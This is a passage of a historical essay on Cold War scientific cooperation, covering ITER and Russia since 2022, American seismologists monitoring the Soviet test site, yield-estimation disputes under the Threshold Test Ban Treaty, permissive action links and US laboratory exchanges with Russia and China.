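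Politics mostly drove cooperation on fusion, rather than the reverse. Khrushchev's opening to the West led to the Harwell lecture, détente led to the 1973 agreement, and Gorbachev's arrival led to ITER. Velikhov agreed when Petrov asked him whether the thaw of 1985 had supplied the momentum. Physicists had wanted a large joint machine for years and had a proposal ready when the leaders needed something to agree on. ITER calls fusion a "perfect 'object'" for showing that Reagan and Gorbachev were serious about ending the tension. The project may have improved the atmosphere a little, and it gave Reagan a concrete result to take home, but the missile negotiations would very probably have gone the same way without it.

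Personal ties are a better argument for fusion's importance. Two of its leaders were also involved in arms control, Artsimovich on missile defence and Velikhov on nuclear testing, where he helped American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in 1986. Years of work with foreigners had taught both men how Western scientists argued and whom to approach. But their influence in Moscow came from Artsimovich's standing in the Academy and Velikhov's friendship with Gorbachev. The Americans Velikhov knew best through fusion, such as Roberts, worked on energy and had no say over weapons. Fusion gave these men practice in dealing with the other side, which they could use when a political opening came.

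ITER's later history also suggests that it owed much to the Cold War. The United States left at the end of the 1990s, when relations with Russia were far easier than in 1985. Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a smaller design. The United States later rejoined, and in November 2006 it signed the ITER agreement in Paris with China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia.

### Since the invasion of Ukraine

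After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia. ITER, by then under construction in the south of France, did not, and could not easily have done so, because its 2006 agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member, as a Russian official of the project told TASS in *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how to end the dependence on Russia, and that the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a country could leave only by its own choice.

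The division of work among ITER's members also protects Russia's place in the project. Europe pays 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each, mostly by making components. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that nobody else supplies the parts Russia makes and that the project would stop without them, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg, where the message was welcome, but the European Parliament gave a similar picture from a hostile position. The summary of its *2022 discharge*, a review of the EU's fusion spending, records members' concern that Russia's role brought a high risk of delay and extra cost.

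Cooperation on ITER has grown a little. Russia and the United States both attended the ITER council meeting in June 2026, and in the same month the project signed a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute covering plasma disruptions and the training of tokamak operators. In July the Russian science minister toured the site and called the project "a unique space of trust" (ITER, 2026). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for the EU, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise.

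ITER is close to what Kissinger had hoped for in the 1970s, a joint project in which every member has too much at stake to leave. Those stakes have protected the project, but they did not restrain Russia in Ukraine, and they have made Europe at least as dependent on Russia as Russia is on Europe.

It did not protect arms control either. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries with no agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant found in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no dialogue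 was taking place. It reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington preferred to seek a better treaty that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November 2026, 41 years to the day after the Geneva summit opened, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's agreed statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits on these weapons and no timetable for negotiating any. The other three points concern reform of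 the United Nations, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court.

Trump said afterwards that an agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it (The Straits Times, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*, 2026). A large part of the difficulty is the difference in numbers. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), so equal limits would either freeze China far behind or allow it to build many more. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, as a possible sign of movement, that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other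 two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue those talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, but both countries kept making parts for ITER.

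## Seismologists at the nuclear test sites, 1985 to 1990

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, about 180 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Geneva experts of 1958 had wanted monitoring posts inside the Soviet Union, but nobody had managed to arrange them until then. The seismologists came from universities, and a private environmental group had raised the money. The Soviet leadership had not yet approved the trip. Unlike work on vaccines or docking systems, the seismologists' measurements were relevant to an arms treaty, because negotiators had needed for almost thirty years to know how the ground shakes near a test site. If joint science ever led directly to a security agreement, the evidence should be clearest here.

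### Gorbachev stops testing

Gorbachev's first nuclear initiative was to stop Soviet tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He said the halt would end at the end of the year unless the United States joined it, but he later extended it. The Reagan administration declined because it wanted to develop new weapons. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, American officials suggested that Moscow had just finished a series of tests and was giving up nothing, and that it might be cheating with small explosions at Semipalatinsk, the site in Kazakhstan. They could hardly suggest cheating at the other Soviet site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, because instruments in nearby Norway monitored it.

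That October Velikhov, the fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, met Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a small arms control group. He recalls in Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History* that on the bus back to their hotel, Velikhov asked whether a private group might come and monitor the halt. Velikhov said in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* that verification had already looked like the main obstacle to a full test ban in 1983 and 1984.

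Von Hippel found three candidates. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators, could not monitor a testing halt that only one side was observing. The US government would not have let Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the government. Its nuclear specialist, the physicist Thomas Cochran, had already thought of a similar project.

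Cochran gives his account in Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026). In January 1986 he drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to allow seismic stations around both countries' test sites. He gave up on the letters after a young Soviet diplomat insisted that they also ask Reagan to join the Soviet halt in testing. At a workshop in Moscow that May, Velikhov left his staff and the visitors to write an agreement one afternoon, and signed it that evening with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman. Velikhov had spent the previous days seeking official approval, which Cochran says he never fully got. American foundations soon gave the project at least $1 million.

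DeWind had consulted the deputy secretary of state, who replied with a short letter that restated American policy but did not ask him to stay home. He and Cochran took this as permission. Soviet permission was harder to get. Cochran landed in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that his team could not go to the test site. He then negotiated a memorandum, which he and Velikhov signed, stating that "the recording of the tests of nuclear weapons is not necessary" to the joint research. The statement conflicted with the team's aim of monitoring a test ban, but it let Soviet officials approve the trip without agreeing that foreigners could measure their weapons. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

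Gorbachev took the project to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, only afterwards. Its hardliners strongly objected to letting foreigners in while the Americans conceded nothing. When Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov after the meeting that they not go ahead, Velikhov says he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Von Hippel heard the story from Velikhov, whom it flatters, but the dates are consistent with it.

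### What the stations recorded

The American team, mainly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, worked with seismologists from the Soviet Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth to set up three stations around the site. The Americans chose seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. The first records showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. The permanent instruments were in boreholes 100 metres deep, where the ground is quieter.

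High-frequency seismic recordings addressed an old worry that a country could hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb during an earthquake. In September 1979, a Norwegian station had recorded a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at the same time as a distant earthquake. Between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, the record shows only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2, the earthquake's signal has faded and the test stands out as a tall spike. Von Hippel explained this to Gorbachev with an overhead projector in July 1986, at the end of a scientists' conference in Moscow. Gorbachev was reserved, but *Pravda*, the party newspaper, put the meeting on its front page.

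The NRDC's stations had no comparable Soviet test to record during the halt. Gorbachev let testing resume in February 1987, after eighteen months without an American response. In September the joint team set off buried chemical explosions, which von Hippel put at ten tons, to show how sensitive the stations were and measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

The Soviet seismologists waited two years for their return visit to Nevada. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence who had opposed the fusion project, apparently learned that the Americans were in Kazakhstan only at a congressional hearing. He then demanded that, as a condition of their visas, the Soviet visitors attend a presentation at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on a different way of measuring explosions.

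### Why a legal test could look illegal

Perle's condition was part of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the 1974 agreement that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Kissinger raised the limit to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. The treaty was not to take effect until 1976, so both sides could spend nearly two years testing large warheads. The Senate had still not approved it ten years later.

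From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusation rested on a formula of the kind that had divided the delegations at Geneva in 1959, linking the P-wave's magnitude m to a yield of Y kilotons:

m = a + b log Y

Seismologists work out the constants a and b from explosions of known size. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b determines how quickly the magnitude grows with the yield. Both depend on the rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the mantle beneath Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less. Distant stations therefore record a larger magnitude for a bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk than for the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

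The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives constants for both sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

If the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the logarithm of the yield would be about 2.18, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.18, or 6.13. An analyst who had only the Nevada formula would subtract 3.87 from that magnitude and divide by 0.86, getting a logarithm of about 2.62, or a yield of about 420 kilotons. The legal test would look like a violation at nearly three times the limit. The formulas come from tests below 150 kilotons, so the 420 is only approximate, but the Nevada formula would certainly give a yield that is much too high.

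American officials knew about the problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an island off Alaska, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that Soviet readings needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. In the example above, the full correction is 0.38 of a magnitude. Subtracting half of that leaves a magnitude of 5.94, which the Nevada formula still converts to about 250 kilotons. The seismologist Evernden and the defence analyst Gerald Marsh argued publicly that neglecting the geology had led to false charges of cheating (Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*).

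The panel chose a method that gives high estimates because people whose job is to catch violations would rather overestimate the size of a rival's tests than underestimate it. But a government that deliberately chooses such a method cannot then treat high estimates as evidence of cheating.

Even with the right correction, yields estimated from P-waves were thought accurate only to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviets might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons while appearing to keep to the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has less than a one in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and is just as likely to be estimated at 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the error made its test look smaller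 or larger. With the best correction, estimates for a few Soviet tests were still above 150 kilotons, but all were within the expected scatter.

Combining independent measurements would also have narrowed the uncertainty. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, together they have a factor of K raised to the power 1/√Z. When K is two, two methods reduce the factor to about 1.6 and three reduce it to about 1.5. The obvious measurements to add were of surface waves and of waves trapped in the Earth's crust, and stations inside the Soviet Union would have recorded both better. This was the best technical argument for building on what the NRDC had started.

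Van der Vink and Christopher Paine were not neutral, and Paine had worked in Congress for a test ban and later joined the NRDC. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, also concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as good as the method the administration preferred. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked them for it.

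### The Joint Verification Experiment

The preferred method was CORRTEX, which Los Alamos had developed. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface time how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield.

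CORRTEX also infers the yield from the way rock moves, although the administration described it as a direct measurement. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. A larger drawback was that engineers had to prepare each measurement in advance with the host's help. They could measure announced tests but not detect secret ones, so the method had no use under a full test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some American officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed demands for a ban.

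Von Hippel thinks the demand for CORRTEX was meant to be impossible to meet, since it required American scientists to work beside a live Soviet warhead. Moscow agreed to it in 1988. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each government carried out one nuclear test, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and scientists from both countries measured each explosion.

CORRTEX gave an embarrassing result for the American test. The *Washington Post* reported a reading of between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department replied that the test conformed to the treaty, which was reasonable because CORRTEX's stated accuracy was only about 30 percent. But officials had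 not allowed the same margin for Soviet tests with high readings.

In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. Paine says that the seismic estimates in the experiment proved more accurate than CORRTEX. Cochran had heard the same but said he did not know whether it was true, and one explosion at each site is too few to tell. Better evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Seismologists could estimate four of these yields using records from Norway, and all four estimates were within 30 percent of the published figures. Moscow had also given Washington the yields of six other explosions and was willing to see them published, but the American government refused to release them.

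In 1990 the two governments finished new verification protocols to the Threshold Treaty, which included on-site measurement. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September, together with a companion treaty on explosions for industrial purposes, and both entered into force that December. By then the treaty's yield limit had little effect on either arsenal. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, before the treaty took effect.

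### A warhead on a cruiser

Velikhov and Cochran chose their next project on a flight back from Nevada. American cruise missiles on ships could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty that became START I to limit them. American negotiators said that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed cruise missile from an ordinary one without intrusive inspection. Someone at the Soviet Academy had told Velikhov of an instrument that could detect a warhead from a mile away. A group of American and Soviet physicists calculated that this was impossible, and Cochran suggested proving it.

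With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the *Slava*, flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for 5 July 1989. The ship had a nuclear cruise missile in one of its launchers. Scientists from the Soviet weapons laboratories opposed the measurement, but Gorbachev overruled them. Steve Fetter, an American physicist who took part, recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that the Soviet side allowed him and Cochran five minutes. They measured the warhead's gamma rays at close range, looking for the energies that identify uranium and plutonium. A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead from farther away, picking up neutrons at 70 metres. The neutrons came from the small amount of plutonium-240 in the warhead's plutonium, whose atoms sometimes split by themselves.

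The experiment supported the American negotiators' position more than the Soviet one. A helicopter could detect that a ship had nuclear weapons aboard, but it could not reliably count them, and it would have to fly within 70 metres of every ship in a fleet. Cochran later said he had known the method could not verify a limit but had seen a chance to do some experiments. START I did not limit these missiles.

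Fetter thinks the experiment, and the visits to secret sites that Velikhov arranged around it, changed American opinion about whether Moscow would accept serious verification. Several members of Congress and two American reporters went along. In 1987 a similar party had visited a radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said was for fighting a missile war. They measured its antenna and found that the radar's wavelength was too long for that, though its location still violated the ABM Treaty. In 1989 Velikhov's guests visited a laser station that a Pentagon publication had described as part of a Soviet Star Wars, and found only low-powered lasers. Before these visits, American analysts had known the sites mainly from the air, and Paine briefed the CIA on the radar when he got home.

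These contacts also led to an agreement nobody had planned. Viktor Mikhailov, whose institute made instruments for Soviet nuclear tests, had sat silently through the NRDC's negotiations in May 1986 and later went to Nevada for the Joint Verification Experiment. He titled his memoir *I Am a Hawk*. In October 1991 he attended a workshop in Washington organised by the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists. Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, found him smoking in the corridor and proposed that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Soviet Union's economic collapse made the proposal attractive to Mikhailov, and the United States and Russia agreed to it in 1993. By 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, which supplied about half the fuel in American nuclear power stations for two decades. Neff's proposal is a much clearer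 case of a private scientist's idea becoming government policy than any of Pugwash's.

### What the seismologists changed

The private project most likely influenced the Threshold Treaty's ratification, four years later, through Congress. In 1986 Paine was working for Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, on a measure to stop funding American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also held back. When the House of Representatives voted in August, he set up a display outside the chamber to show members that Americans were already monitoring the Soviet site. The House passed the measure, which surprised even campaigners for a ban. The Senate never passed it, but in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* he says that the pressure forced Reagan to accept a staged return to test-ban talks, beginning with verification of the Threshold Treaty. By this account, the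 scientists, who wanted a full ban, helped bring about the ratification of a treaty they cared little about.

Paine also calls the Joint Verification Experiment an attempt by the administration "to take away the baton from us", and says that one could almost see it as the two weapons establishments colluding to keep testing. A Soviet foreign ministry official told him in 1990 that, once the halt had failed to change Washington's position, Moscow was trying to avoid offending the Americans in the test talks because it wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. If so, the Soviet Union accepted CORRTEX for reasons that had little to do with seismology.

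Moscow had also already accepted intrusive inspection under the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, which let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases. Admitting Americans to Semipalatinsk nine months later was therefore a smaller step than it would have been in 1985. The NRDC's stations came before the INF Treaty and may have made foreign inspectors easier for Soviet officials to imagine, but no document shows that they did. American seismic stations on Soviet soil were not an entirely new idea either. In 1979 the United States had proposed one at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then it had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington would not export the equipment.

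Gorbachev had stopped testing before any American seismologist was involved. In January 1986 he sent Reagan a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2000, and von Hippel wrote in Physics Today (2013) that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race. The foreign scientists could still help him against his opponents at home. Von Hippel thinks his own July presentation was meant to win over the hardliners. The monitoring may have helped Gorbachev extend the halt, but not get anything in return.

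Evangelista, who argued for Pugwash's influence, makes a stronger case here. *The paradox of state strength* credits a transnational community of disarmament advocates with considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. The paradox is that these advocates became freer to argue but less effective as the Soviet system loosened after 1989. While power was concentrated at the top, they had needed only an ally who could reach Gorbachev.

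One document does show scientists' arguments reaching Gorbachev. On 11 February 1987 von Hippel and a colleague visited Sakharov, newly back from exile, and discussed whether Moscow should stop tying nuclear cuts to limits on Reagan's missile shield. Sakharov planned to say publicly that it should. The KGB had bugged the apartment, and its chairman sent Gorbachev a transcript. Later that month Gorbachev dropped that condition for the INF Treaty. The transcript is better evidence of scientists' influence than anything from the archives on the ABM Treaty, but it is not proof. Others were privately giving Gorbachev the same advice, and the passages underlined in the transcript, presumably by him, were mostly facts about the balance of forces.

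Data made much less difference in Washington. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, opposed a full test ban because they wanted to go on testing. If uncertainty had been the real obstacle, Reagan's administration would have welcomed the stations.

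Some of the seismologists' work carried over into the CTBT, the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. The Air Force took over funding of the NRDC's stations in 1988. Once it was clear that the Soviet Union would admit foreign instruments, a consortium of American universities negotiated a larger network with the Soviet Academy. Eleven of its stations were operating in the former Soviet Union by 1993, and a similar number in the United States sent data to Russia. Seismic stations on members' own territory became a central part of the CTBT's monitoring system. CORRTEX had no role in that system because it measured planned tests, using a cable lowered beside the nuclear device.

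The project's influence on Congress also lasted. In October 1992 Bush signed a law that halted American testing but allowed up to 15 more tests to fix problems with warheads, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. It also required the government to negotiate a full ban. The Clinton administration decided it did not need the 15 tests. Von Hippel traces this law to the pressure that began with the stations in Kazakhstan, and Markey's vote in 1986 supports this view. But the Senate took six years to follow the House. By then, protests in Kazakhstan, after two tests leaked radioactive gas in 1989, had helped to close Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and France had stopped testing. The seismologists made it harder to argue that nobody could check a ban, and these events removed most of the other arguments against one. Without the private project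 there would probably still have been a CTBT in the 1990s, but it would have started more slowly and with less experience of stations on Russian soil.

The Senate refused to ratify the CTBT in 1999. Von Hippel asked Pete Domenici, a Republican senator who seemed at least ambivalent about voting against it, why the whole party had opposed the treaty. Domenici told him that the majority leader had made it a matter of party discipline.

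## Sharing nuclear safety methods with rivals, 1962 to 1999

The seismologists in Kazakhstan gathered evidence that one government could use to check another, but other scientists worked on helping a rival keep its own weapons safe. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed Americans, so better Soviet safeguards would have protected Americans too, with or without a treaty. Of the Cold War cases, this one is closest in purpose to work on AI safety, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses it as a precedent.

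### A lock worth copying

The best-known safeguard is the permissive action link (PAL), which Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, describes as a combination lock for nuclear weapons. It interrupts the warhead's arming circuits until the crew enters a code, which senior commanders withhold until they decide to release the weapon. Designers try to build the lock so deeply into the warhead that a thief cannot wire around it.

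Permissive action links (PALs) protect against terrorists, enemy soldiers who capture a weapon, and American crews who act on their own or under pressure. But according to Bellovin, the original worry was America's allies, whose forces had American weapons within reach. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him the options eight days earlier.

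That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would learn of them. He shared the principle, which was to put a coded switch between the crew and the arming circuit, but left Soviet engineers to work out the details. This posed little risk to the United States, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, and knowing that American weapons had locks would not help anyone guess the codes.

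One objection to sharing even this much is that a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire, which would cancel some of the gain. It is also hard to show that the speech changed anything. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from disobedient officers, and they could well have developed locks without an American hint.

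### The accidents agreement of 1971

The two governments reached a formal agreement on nuclear accidents nine years later, through the SALT negotiations. Early in those talks, each side found that the other was also worried about accidental war. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hot line between Washington and Moscow. Both agreements were ready by the summer, and the governments signed them on 30 September 1971, eight months before the ABM Treaty.

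The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) commits each government to maintain and improve its own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". If one of its weapons might detonate by accident or without authority, in a way that could create a risk of war, it must tell the other side at once and do everything it can to make the weapon harmless. Each must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. It must give notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other side. They use the hot line for urgent messages. The agreement has no end date and no provision for verification.

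The agreement requires the two governments to talk when something has gone wrong or might look alarming, but each can prevent accidents in its own way without describing its safeguards to the other. McNaughton's speech came first, but the State Department's account traces the agreement to the SALT delegations and mentions no scientific exchange. The political opening that produced the missile talks adequately explains the agreement.

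### What makes a safety method hard to share

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that complex safety methods are harder for rivals to share than simple ones. Rivals can pass on a simple idea with little contact, but a complex method requires their experts to work closely together. This risks exposing each side's secrets, so they need a high degree of trust. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that Ding based this argument on cases where the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

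The requirement of one-point safety is an example of what he means by complexity. Many nuclear warheads use ordinary explosive to squeeze a metal core evenly from all sides. A fire or a fall might set off the explosive at only one point, and a warhead is one-point safe if it then produces no significant nuclear yield. The principle is as easy to state as that of a lock, but engineers can't judge whether a particular warhead meets it without knowing the shape and materials of its core and explosive, which are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. An American who helped a foreign laboratory with this would have to learn how its weapons worked, and good advice would reveal something about American ones.

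PALs also range from simple to complex. The idea of a PAL is easy to share, but a lock that a skilled thief cannot bypass has to be built into the weapon's design.

### The Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it left a huge nuclear complex in a country with little money and a weak government. Congress funded a programme, named after Senators Nunn and Lugar, to help Russia and other former Soviet states keep their weapons, materials and experts secure. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, also began working directly with their Russian counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the Russian laboratories in 1992.

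From 1994 to 2005, a formal programme called the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange covered some of the most sensitive work. Scientists from the two countries developed better ways to store and monitor nuclear materials and to verify disarmament. They agreed security rules beforehand, mostly shared procedures and general techniques, and kept particular weapon designs out of the exchange. They also did basic research together. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recommends basic research as the best way to start because it builds trust and a working relationship.

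The Russian exchanges fit Ding's argument. The work was complex, the contact was close, and the scientists came to trust one another. Some of that trust dated from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Viktor Mikhailov, one of its Soviet participants, was Russia's minister of atomic energy by 1993. The two sides were also roughly equal. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had much to learn from the other about making a bomb work.

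However, Washington would hardly have allowed such contacts in 1985, whatever its scientists thought of Soviet scientists. It allowed them in the 1990s because it feared the theft of Russian material more than the loss of American secrets, and Russia accepted them partly because it was short of money. Ding's argument explains well how close the cooperation had to be, but the Soviet collapse is a better explanation of why the governments permitted it.

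### The Chinese laboratories

China's weapons scientists wanted help with nuclear safety but mostly did not get it. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had promoted PALs at home, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in 1980 or 1982 (Hecker gives both dates). His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and they asked for help with PALs. Officials at the US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

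The legal argument for refusing was weak. The NPT forbids giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and it forbids helping countries without such weapons to make them. A PAL is a lock rather than a weapon, and China had had the bomb since 1964. Secrecy was a better reason to refuse. The idea of a PAL had been public for almost twenty years, so the Chinese were presumably asking about the engineering, which we would expect Washington to withhold if Ding's argument is right.

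Contacts grew anyway, largely through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quiet links to the weapons programme. In 1988 he brought five of its scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Two were full weapons scientists, and the other three, as the Chinese knew, were associated with intelligence analysis. Both sides evidently expected to learn something about the other's arsenal from these visits.

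In 1994 Hecker's laboratory summarised for Washington what it had learned about China's warheads. Chinese designers had focused on making them reliable and depended on strict handling rules for safety. The warheads were apparently not one-point safe, and they did not seem to contain insensitive high explosive, which fire or impact will not easily set off. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, Hecker saw that security was lax or absent. He proposed joint work on basic science, guarding and accounting for nuclear materials, and weapon safety, which had particularly interested the Chinese.

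The State Department approved contacts that July but confined them to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, the measures that stop nuclear material from going missing. Officials from six government bodies supervised the work. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Those officials would have felt justified if they had known about a test that took place during Hecker's next visit. In October 1994 he and four colleagues spent several days at the weapons laboratory in Mianyang, where their hosts said that China needed a few more tests to make its weapons safer. On 7 October, while the Americans were there, China exploded a device at Lop Nur without telling them. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, that test proved principles for more advanced warheads that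 later allowed China to put several on one missile. The hosts' explanation was partly true, because a test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive explosive. China was making its warheads both safer and more capable in the same series of tests, and foreign advice on safety might have helped with both.

The permitted cooperation began slowly, with workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing officials how to combine the equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear materials into one system.

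### The Cox Report

By then a scandal was growing in Washington. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox, formed to investigate the loss of missile technology through satellite launches, took up the case. Its classified report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. American officials discouraged further contact with Chinese scientists, and China broke off relations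 with the laboratories.

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably speeded up its work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts and noted their possible value for safety and non-proliferation. Congress ignored this advice. The informant came forward two years before the first joint project, so his material cannot have come from those projects. It could have come from the earlier visits, which had begun in 1978, but nobody has shown that it did. The charge resembled the one against the détente exchanges, but there was much better evidence that a theft had taken place.

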